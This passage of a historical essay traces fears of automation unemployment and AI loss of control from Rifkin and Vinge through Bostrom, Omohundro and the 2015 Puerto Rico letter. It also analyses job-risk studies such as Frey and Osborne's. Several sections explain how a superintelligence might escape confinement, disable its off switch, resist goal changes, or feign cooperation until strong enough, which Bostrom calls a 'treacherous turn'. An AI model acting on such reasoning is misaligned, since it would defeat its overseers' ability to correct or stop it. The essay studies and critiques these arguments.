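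Jeremy Rifkin, a writer and activist, revived the fear of job loss in *The End of Work* (1995). He argued that farming, manufacturing and services were all shedding workers at once, so no growing sector was left to take them in. He expected the new knowledge industries to employ only an elite. He estimated that machines could replace more than 90 million of the 124 million jobs in the United States. Like Keynes, he wanted a shorter working week, and he also wanted governments to pay people to work in charities and community organisations.

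Official American figures for the period went against both men.

| Year | People in work | Share of adults in work | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 100.8 million | 57.9% | 9.6% |
| 1995 | 124.9 million | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| 2000 | 136.9 million | 64.4% | 4.0% |

Recovery from a deep recession and the growing number of women in paid work explain part of the rise in employment, but neither could have happened if employers had been running out of work for people to do. In the five years after Rifkin's book, the economy added twelve million workers while computers and the internet spread through offices. The wage data fit Leontief's prediction a little better. After inflation, ordinary American workers earned less an hour in 1995 than in 1979, as they might if they were keeping their jobs by accepting lower pay. But foreign competition and weaker unions could have had the same effect,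 and pay rose again in the late 1990s. Leontief's prediction held up better than Rifkin's during the boom, mainly because he had given no date, which made it harder to test.

### Vinge's thirty years

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented a paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "the human era" would end shortly afterwards. As a symptom of the approaching change, machines would take higher and higher-level jobs until "true technological unemployment" finally arrived.

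Vinge took the runaway process from Good's 1965 paper but thought Good had avoided discussing its worst consequence. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people would no more be their tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He called the arrival of such machines a singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, when they could no longer imagine the far future convincingly. He considered the physical extinction of humanity possible, but thought other outcomes might be more frightening.

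The most original part of Vinge's paper is his reasoning about why people probably could not prevent or contain such a machine. He argued that if governments banned it, somebody else would build it for the great military and economic advantages. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, had suggested confining superhuman machines and checking their answers before using them. Vinge thought confinement would fail, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year of planning for the prisoner would last about thirty-two seconds for the jailers, and the prisoner would eventually give them helpful advice that also let the prisoner escape. He also argued against building in rules like Asimov's, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted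 version.

Vinge's prison argument is stronger evidence that confining a machine would be difficult than that it would be impossible. Thinking quickly would not give the machine facts that its keepers withhold, and Vinge assumed without argument that it would want to escape. His point about competition does not depend on that assumption.

Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023. By then computers could converse fluently and write programs, but nobody had built a machine with greater than human intelligence in his sense, and people still ran the world. By October 2026 machines could outperform experts at many intellectual tasks, and researchers disagreed about how much remained. Because a critic had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, Vinge had also given a looser range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after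 2030. That range has four years left. He also wrote that it would count against his forecast if improvements in computer hardware levelled off in the early 2000s. Individual processors did stop getting much faster around 2005, but engineers kept increasing total computing power by running many of them at once.

Vinge had published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and for years it circulated mostly among enthusiasts. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects an email-list debate about whether humans could understand their successors at all. Vinge took part, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, who soon made the control of such machines his life's work.

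### Joy's warning and the replies

These ideas reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Wired, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology, published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written software that much of the internet ran on. He dated his anxiety to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who told him that people would soon merge with robots. Joy had thought of conscious robots as science fiction, but now someone he respected was telling him they were close.

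Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, in which Joy found a disturbing passage describing two possible outcomes if machines did all the work. People might let machines make more and more decisions until switching them off "would amount to suicide", an argument Butler had made in 1872. Or a small elite might keep control of the machines and, no longer needing anyone else's labour, kill the rest of humanity or let it die out. Joy then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He called Kaczynski criminally insane but felt he had to answer the reasoning.

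Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher, had described a third route to extinction, in which robot-run companies would compete for land, energy and materials until people could no longer afford to live. This would require neither a revolt nor a cruel elite. Governments could delay it by taxing the robots and using the money to support people. Joy quoted the passage with alarm. It extends Leontief's comparison with horses to human extinction, and it links the fear of job loss to the fear of extinction more directly than *R.U.R.* does, since people die because they have nothing left to sell.

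Joy's argument concerned engineered organisms and molecular machines as much as robots. All three, he wrote, could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. None required rare materials like uranium, so a small group might cause a disaster with knowledge alone. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, a doubling about every eighteen months, and thought intelligent robots might then be possible. He drew on fiction, mentioning Asimov, the Borg of *Star Trek* and a Frank Herbert novel about an engineered plague.

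Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up some lines of research altogether. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 treaty that followed. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check for technologies that companies developed for profit, and that inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. Kurzweil accepted many of the dangers but replied that banning whole fields would sacrifice their benefits and drive the work underground. The Soviet Union also weakened Joy's case by running a secret biological weapons programme for years after it signed the 1972 treaty.

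John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social effects of technology, accused Bill Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They recalled that futurists of the 1950s had predicted either a nuclear power plant in every home or a nuclear apocalypse, and that both predictions left out the protesters, regulators and treaties that slowed the industry down. Consumer boycotts were already slowing genetically modified food in the same way. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy.

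They were right that molecular machines were nowhere near ready. Joy expected working ones within about twenty years, and that did not happen. Their argument about social forces is a weaker objection than it looks, because Joy was asking for the same kind of public resistance that they expected. They judged robots by the machines of their day, dismissing "Terminator-like fantasies" because robots could not learn in any significant way. They also thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. That was a fair description of 2000, but their reassurance, like that of Lighthill's readers, depended on machines continuing to fall short of expectations.

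## An argument for catastrophe without rebellious robots, 2000–2014

On 27 July 2000, three months after Joy's article appeared in Wired, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky was twenty and had no university post. At first he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, but within a few years he came to think that one with badly chosen goals would probably kill everyone. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) later described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

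The case that Wiener and Good had begun was rebuilt mostly by Yudkowsky's circle, a philosopher at Oxford, and a computer scientist with his own small company in California. In their version, a machine could cause a catastrophe without malice, consciousness, or a wish to be free. Few AI researchers took notice of the argument.

### Why a film is not evidence

Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called their mistake generalization from fictional evidence, a phrase that LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces to a talk he gave in 2003. He explained it in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, now on the website Read the Sequences.

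The mistake is to treat fiction as if it had happened. A person who hears "suppose we build a very smart AI" and answers that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator* is using the film as a historical precedent, even though they know it isn't real. Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same. When somebody cited a character in a Vinge novel to argue that brain implants would not make people much more powerful, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

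Even a careful novelist cannot write a forecast, because a forecaster can give several outcomes with a probability for each and a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky parodied a novel written like a forecast, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. He also measured evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking out a future as detailed as the one in *The Matrix* might take 100 bits. After 98 of them four candidates would be left, so nearly all the evidence is needed to narrow the possibilities to a few, and anyone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

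Films can therefore make a particular disaster, such as a war against marching robots, seem much likelier than the evidence warrants. But they can also make people worry too little. The essay quotes the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who said that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly and with no successor, because that wouldn't be much fun to watch. Viewers get used to a long struggle that the heroes can win. They also come to see the subject as entertainment. Yudkowsky thought there was hardly a better way to skew the debate than to make everyone start by refuting *The Terminator*. A sceptic who has shown that the film is silly may feel that he has dealt with the danger too.

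Some critics found this dismissal of science fiction convenient. In January 2008, Amor Mundi's *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* quoted a reader who called it "the latest gambit among some of the hard-core futurists". The reader had a point, since Yudkowsky and his allies invented scenarios of their own. An invented scenario can support an argument only if the conclusion follows from premises that readers can check. The best known of these scenarios, about paperclips, should meet that standard too.

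### The paperclip machine

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He thought it could have almost any motive. It might want only to serve humanity, with no desire to revolt. If its sole goal were instead to make as many paperclips as possible, it would resist any attempt to change that goal and turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

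The machine in this example kills people because they live on a planet made of useful material, not because it hates them. Its makers are a "well-meaning team of programmers" who made a big mistake when they designed its goals. Wiener's automatic bottle factory similarly ruined its owner by doing too much of what he had asked for, but it lacked the power to ruin everybody else. Bostrom also worried about a superintelligence that served only its creators, and about one that built a "false utopia" in which people had permanently lost something essential, much as they do in Williamson's "With Folded Hands".

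Bostrom proposed making friendliness to people the machine's top goal. He expected it to stay friendly, because a true friend does not want to become someone who would hurt you. But the same reasoning gives the paperclip machine a reason to refuse correction, so the argument is reassuring only if the programmers get the goal right the first time. He nevertheless concluded that people should build a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons made with molecular machines.

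### Omohundro's chess robot

Bostrom had not explained in detail why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would start taking things over. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro did so in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He used the word "drives" for tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. An earlier speaker had discussed military robots, and Omohundro argued that chess machines could be dangerous too, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

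Suppose a robot's only goal is to play good chess, and it is intelligent enough to predict how its actions will affect the world. A better algorithm would improve every game it plays from then on, so it has reason to rewrite its own software. If its makers lock it out of its code, it has reason to find a way around the lock, and it might build a second machine to do the forbidden work. A change to its goal would mean less chess in future, so it has reason to prevent one. It can't play chess while it is off, so it has reason to stop people unplugging it. Extra computers and energy would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom they belong to.

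Omohundro also used economics to argue that advanced machines would become consistent in pursuing their goals. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for tickets and end up where he started with less money. According to the theorem Omohundro cited, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it assigned a number to every outcome and chose the action with the highest expected value. He thought a machine that could examine itself would remove its inconsistencies before anyone exploited them.

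Bostrom later found a weakness in this reasoning. An agent that never meets a bookmaker able to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by holding them, and avoids the effort of making them consistent. A real machine might therefore never become as single-minded as the chess robot. The argument that a machine would resist being unplugged still requires it to pursue its goal steadily enough for an interruption to count as a loss, though it need not be perfectly consistent.

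The wording of the goal matters too. If the robot's goal is to raise the number in its own record of games won, it can change the number and give up chess, like the laboratory rats that ignored food to keep pressing a lever that stimulated their brains. It might still have reason to stop anyone from resetting the record.

### Two claims about goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned these ideas into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, because these would help them achieve their final ones. Bostrom listed survival, keeping their present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

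Bostrom used the orthogonality thesis to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to want paperclips. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on any future Tuesday and would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Philosophers may call this man irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging his life so that all his pain fell on Tuesdays. Bostrom argued that even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan superbly without understanding them. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to be stupid, which would probably not stay intelligent for long.

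The orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligence with a terrible goal is possible. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build one that calculated the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. But engineers do not pick goals at random, and the thesis provides no estimate of how likely they are to get one badly wrong.

Many people find even the possibility hard to accept. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values." A machine able to outwit people would certainly know that they did not want a planet full of paperclips, but it might not care, just as a confidence trickster can know what his victims want without wanting it for them.

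Mitchell's objection is stronger as a point about design. If a machine can work out what people mean, its makers may be able to make that its goal instead of writing the goal down themselves. In 2003 Bostrom had suggested asking a superintelligence to help work out the real intention behind a request. This would work only if the machine already aimed to answer honestly, so it has the same problem as Good's hope that a docile machine would explain how to control it.

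Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, and nobody would call this a drive. A machine could resist destruction for the same kind of reason, without feeling anything.

A modest goal may not be safe either. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check the count again and again, because each check would make success very slightly more certain. It would never have reason to stop if its goal gave it no reason to save those resources. If the goal included even a small penalty for each check, the machine would stop once the gain from another check was smaller than the penalty. The example is therefore a warning about goals that include no penalty for using resources, and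 designers could add one.

Bostrom noted several limits to the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent with equally powerful rivals, or without an easy way to expand, might find that seizing resources was not worth the trouble. Software that can copy itself might have no reason to protect any particular computer. Better technology is also useful only for certain goals. Bostrom gave the example of the Luddites, writing that handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose looms that made the industry more efficient but their own skills worthless. An intelligent agent would likewise reject an improvement that harmed its goals.

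### The off switch in numbers

Suppose a machine scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 if somebody switches it off first, and there is a 10 per cent chance of that happening. The machine can disable the switch, but the time and effort this takes would lower its score by 0.02. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it is sure to finish, and its score is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A machine that chooses the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch even if it has no fear of death.

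The machine gains from disabling the switch only if the value lost in disabling it is less than the chance of interruption multiplied by the value of finishing. In this example, that product is 0.10. If the chance of interruption were 1 per cent, the machine would leave the switch alone, with an expected value of 0.99. According to an article in Scientific American, a robot sent to fetch coffee would have "a strong incentive" to disable its off switch. But the incentive would be weak if people hardly ever interrupted the robot, and its makers could weaken it further by putting the switch out of reach.

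The example also assumes the machine knows about the switch, can disable it without anyone stopping it, and values nothing except finishing. Above all, it assumes the machine is certain that finishing is good even when somebody is trying to prevent it.

If the machine is uncertain about its goal, the result can reverse. Suppose it aims to do what its owner wants but is not sure the owner wants this task finished. It expects the owner to switch it off in 10 per cent of cases, and only when finishing would do harm, which it values at −1. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90. Disabling the switch is now worth only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.02 = 0.78, because the machine would go ahead and do the harm, so it does better by leaving the switch alone.

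Owners sometimes switch off a machine by mistake when it was doing well. The table gives the machine's expected values when some switch-offs are mistakes and the rest prevent harm. Finishing would have been worth 1 where the switch-off was a mistake, and the harm prevented in the other cases is worth −1.

| Share of switch-offs that are mistakes | Leaving the switch alone | Disabling it |
|---|---|---|
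| None | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Half | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 60 per cent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The machine will leave the switch alone unless it estimates that more than 60 per cent of the owner's interventions are mistakes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later made this kind of uncertainty central to his proposals for safe machines. The safeguard works only if somebody gives the machine the aim of doing what its owner wants and the machine remains unsure what that is. A machine that had observed its owner for years might become confident, rightly or wrongly, that it knew better, and the last row of the table would then apply.

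### Does the argument project human ambition onto machines?

Omohundro recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) that people in his audiences had stood up, "red in the face", to shout objections. A common objection was that he was treating machines as if they were people. People try to stay alive and compete for power because ancestors who did so successfully left more children. A computer has no such ancestors, so it is not obvious why it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it.

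Omohundro replied that self-protection comes from having a goal and doesn't require having evolved. A robot can't play chess if it is switched off, and companies and committees also protect themselves in order to get things done. He admitted that the logic fails for a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. Bostrom turned the accusation around, using an example of Yudkowsky's. Covers of old science-fiction magazines showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find the same things attractive as the artist did. Bostrom thought it would be just as naive to assume that a superintelligence would be kind, curious or humble.

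*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, raises a better objection. A chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. The program compares moves, and disabling a power switch is not one of them. This is true of every chess program anyone had built, and of Arthur Samuel's checkers program before them. Omohundro's argument applies only to a machine that represents itself, the switch and the people nearby, and can act on all of them.

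The argument therefore does not depend on projecting human ambition onto machines, but it applies to fewer machines than Omohundro's chess robots suggested. It concerns systems that pursue goals in the open world, and in 2008 none was capable enough to test it. Even people who accepted the argument disagreed about how hard it would be to remove the tendencies it described. Omohundro wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that giving machines safe goals was extremely hard, while Yudkowsky expected it to be so hard that people would probably fail.

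### The experts at Asilomar

Mainstream researchers examined these worries in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on the long-term future of AI while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five members, none from the Singularity Institute. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, chosen partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms.

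Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel's subgroup on the subject suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Its members still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was.

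The interim report gives little reason for its confidence apart from the pace of the field, which it says AI scientists found somewhat disappointing. It describes loss of control mainly as a fear spread by popular novels and films, which Yudkowsky had said should not be the starting point for discussion. It does not consider whether a machine with a goal would have reason to resist correction, although Omohundro had published his paper the year before. The panel's scepticism is good evidence of what leading researchers expected in 2009, but it does not answer Omohundro's argument.

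The panel took job loss more seriously, at least in private. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reported that members generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence but thought it a legitimate concern that machines would destroy "a widening range of jobs". The interim report does not mention employment. Not all members agreed about superintelligence, and one, David McAllester, told a colleague who wrote for the blog Computational Complexity that machines would definitely outthink people eventually, and might do so within a couple of decades.

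In the slides for his talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman, the other chairman, recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because computers had at last begun to see and hear. This advance came from neural networks, which many of the researchers had given up on. Selman still counted common sense among the unknowns. His test was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", in which a computer would have to work out whether "it" meant the ball or the table. Researchers now thought such machines might arrive sooner, but the argument that they would be dangerous had not changed since 2009.

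### *Superintelligence*

In 2014 Bostrom set out the whole case in a book, *Superintelligence*, which reached far more readers than his papers had. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning that he and later writers share as follows. People have difficulty specifying exactly what they want a machine to do. Whatever its goal, the machine is likely to adopt instrumental goals such as survival. It may improve itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. When people notice that it is doing something they did not intend and try to correct it, it resists, and by then they cannot overcome its resistance.

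The conclusion can be doubtful even if each of the five steps is plausible. As an illustration, if each step had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 per cent, which would still be an enormous risk. The third step may also be unnecessary, because a machine might become too powerful to correct if it ran in thousands of copies, or if people put it in charge of things they could not do without.

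*Superintelligence* describes several ways more intelligent machines could take control, which Turing had not done. Its examples include hacking, manipulating people and inventing new technology. Bostrom also argued that a machine would have reason to cooperate while it was too weak to win, because its makers would shut it down or change it if it resisted. Once it was strong enough, it would stop cooperating, a change he called the treacherous turn.

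The treacherous turn makes the theory hard to test, because a machine that behaves well for years might be safe or might be biding its time. It also weakens a company's most natural reassurance, that its product has never misbehaved. But a machine would have to be quite capable to work out that it should hide its aims, and even more capable to hide them well. If Bostrom was right, less capable systems might try to resist their makers so clumsily that people could catch them.

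## Both fears reach newspapers and surveys, 2013–2021

In September 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated that computers put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk. By January 2015 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had both warned that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity, and leading AI researchers had signed a letter calling for work on keeping it under control. Some of the same people helped raise both fears. In their paper, Frey and Osborne thanked Nick Bostrom for his suggestions, a year before he published *Superintelligence*.

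### How 47 per cent was calculated

Economists had mostly assumed that computers could take over only routine tasks, those with rules a programmer could write down. In 2004 two of them gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task without such rules. Six years later Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, concluded that a machine with enough data could learn almost any task outside three areas they called bottlenecks: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, having original ideas, and dealing with people.

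They began with a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations, choosing the ones they felt surest how to label. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought existing technology could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then took nine scores from the database, including those for finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to measure the bottlenecks.

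A statistical program learned how the nine scores related to the 70 labels and applied the pattern to all 702 occupations. It gave each occupation a number, *f*, assuming that occupations with similar scores have similar values of *f*, and converted *f* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*f*). An *f* of 0 gives 50 per cent, and an *f* of about 0.85 gives 70 per cent, Frey and Osborne's threshold for high risk. Occupations above that threshold employed 47 per cent of the workforce they studied, or about 65 million people. Another 19 per cent worked in medium-risk occupations and 33 per cent in low-risk ones.

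To check the program, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this with a hundred random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. The experts had therefore labelled the occupations consistently, but nobody could check whether the labels were correct, because there was no list of occupations that computers had actually taken over.

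The program could also overrule the experts, as some of its results show.

| Occupation | Experts' label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyors | Automatable | 38% |
| Judicial law clerks | Automatable | 41% |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | Automatable | 69% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | Not automatable | 69% |
| Writers and authors | None | 3.8% |
| Application software developers | None | 4.2% |

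Delivery drivers and maids received the same probability despite having opposite labels. Both fell just below the cutoff, so neither occupation counted towards the 47 per cent.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and said only that the automation might come within "perhaps a decade or two". These cautions were repeated less often than the number. An article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, traced most headlines about massive job losses to the study, which other academic works had by then cited more than 4,300 times. *Oops the predicted 47 percent of job loss from AI didn't happen* (2022), an article from the think tank ITIF, still described the study as an estimate that the jobs "would likely be eliminated"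 within twenty years. According to the New Statesman, one of the chief architects of Finland's 2017–2018 basic income trial also cited the study. The Triple Revolution's signers had asked Lyndon Johnson for a guaranteed income in 1964 for much the same reason.

### Counting tasks instead of occupations

People with the same job title may do quite different work, and machines usually take over particular tasks. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) started from this objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* and estimated that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, commissioned their work.

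The three economists used an international survey in which workers reported what they did in their jobs. They matched the American respondents to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation by occupation. Because the survey's job categories were broad, each person had several possible probabilities, and a repeated calculation gave most weight to those that best fitted the person's answers. The economists then estimated how the probability varied with people's tasks, education and other characteristics, and used the result to predict each worker's probability. Across 21 countries, an average of 9 per cent of workers had a probability above 70 per cent. The share ranged from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

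Bookkeeping clerks and shop assistants illustrate where the difference comes from. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks could do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Shop assistants had a probability of 92 per cent, but only 4 per cent of them could do their job without either.

The 9 per cent estimate rests on the same expert labels as the 47 per cent estimate, so it is not an independent judgement of what computers can do. Much of the gap arises because only workers above a fixed probability of automation count as high-risk. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a probability of 75 per cent. The first method counts all 100 as high-risk. Now suppose 25 of them work alone and have a probability of 96 per cent, while the other 75 deal with customers and have a probability of 68 per cent.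 The average is still 75 per cent, but the second method counts only the 25 who work alone. The high-risk share falls by three-quarters with no change in the experts' view of the technology.

Arntz and her colleagues were right that Frey and Osborne treated occupations as too uniform, but their own method has a different weakness. It assumes that a job will always need the tasks people do now. A business that can rearrange the work may not need a machine that can do the old job. A shop assistant talks to customers, but an online shop can replace her without holding a conversation. Frey and Osborne gave a similar example from Amazon's warehouses, where robots did not have to recognise their surroundings because their makers had stuck bar codes on the floor.

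Arntz and colleagues also said that even their lower figure was not a forecast of unemployment, because firms adopt machines slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere. They expected less educated workers to be hurt most.

### What happened to the jobs

The two decades Frey and Osborne considered in 2013 do not end until 2033, so it is too early for a final verdict, but the first years were far better for workers than the headlines had suggested. The OECD's 2021 paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* found that employment had grown in every country it studied, and faster in those that had faced higher risk in 2012. Within countries, however, employment rose by 6 per cent in high-risk occupations and 18 per cent in low-risk ones. *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs* describes a US government study of eleven occupations thought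 to be vulnerable to AI. Employment in them grew by 13.9 per cent on average between 2008 and 2018, and the number of interpreters and translators grew by nearly half.

The same pattern continued into the 2020s. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with American employment from 2019 to 2024. Occupations with high or medium risk did worse than low-risk ones, although wages rose in all three groups. The ranking was therefore roughly right, but it deserves only modest credit. Routine jobs were already in decline, and for 2013 to 2018 the probabilities added nothing to forecasts based only on how routine a job was.

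Frey and Osborne were more clearly wrong about which work machines would remain unable to do. The table above gives writers and application developers probabilities of about 4 per cent because both jobs scored highly for originality. By 2026 AI systems were writing fluent prose and large amounts of software. Broady and her colleagues cite a newer measure, based on how people used Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, in which writing, editing and programming rank among the most exposed work. Frey and Osborne partly anticipated this. They wrote that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable" and imagined algorithms that learn to write programs from a description, but their nine scores could not reflect that possibility.

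Frey and Osborne kept the same probabilities when a journal published their study in 2017, according to a comparison of the two versions in *The atomic structure of work* (2026). *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that jobs with higher risk on the 2013 figures tended to be less satisfying and meaningful, while jobs more exposed on a 2023 estimate were slightly more satisfying. But exposure was still a poor guide to job loss. Broady and her colleagues found that employment and wages grew overall between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where AI was most applicable.

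### Hawking's article and Musk's demon

Loss of control made the front page of the New York Times in 2009, when the paper covered the Asilomar panel. It became a lasting subject for newspapers in 2014, helped by the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a dying researcher whose colleagues copy his mind into a computer. On 1 May, with the film in cinemas, the London Independent published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* by Hawking, Russell and two colleagues, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek (2014). They warned that dismissing very intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" might be "our worst mistake in history".

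The article described self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri as early results of an arms race between companies. It also compared AI with a text message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. The four scientists argued that people would be unlikely to reply that they would leave the lights on, yet were responding to AI in much the same way. They wrote that AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether it could be controlled at all.

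The alien comparison is a good answer to people who think a danger decades away needs no preparation, but it assumes that the aliens are certain to come, and many critics disputed whether machines would ever surpass people. The article also complained that only a few small institutes did serious research on the subject. Three of its four authors advised one of these institutes, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted that week, and Tegmark had helped found another, the Future of Life Institute. The Independent's note on the authors listed their academic posts, prizes and books but neither of these connections. Readers would have wanted to know about them, though they do not make the argument wrong.

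Hawking was the only author named in the headline, although he worked on black holes and Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook. The scientists had used the film *Transcendence* to argue that the danger was not fictional, but some readers responded by mentioning other films. The blogger Wei recommended an earlier version of the text, published online in April, in a post called *We should take Skynet seriously*, which referred to the computer in *The Terminator*. *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, repeated a critic's comparison with *2001*, though its writer admitted that he had not seen *Transcendence*.

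Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, recalling stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. He also suggested national or international regulation.

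Musk's image made a good headline but was a poor summary of the book he had recommended, because Bostrom's paperclip machine does harm without a demon's malice. Norbert Wiener's genie, which does what people ask even when they have asked for the wrong thing, would have been a better comparison. The demon did capture one part of the argument, the overconfidence of the person who summons it.

### The letter from Puerto Rico

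In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for AI researchers, economists and people worried about superintelligence. Shortly afterwards it published an open letter, which thousands of people eventually signed. They included Hawking, Musk, Facebook's head of AI research Yann LeCun, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed, six years after reporting their panel's scepticism about large-scale loss of control.

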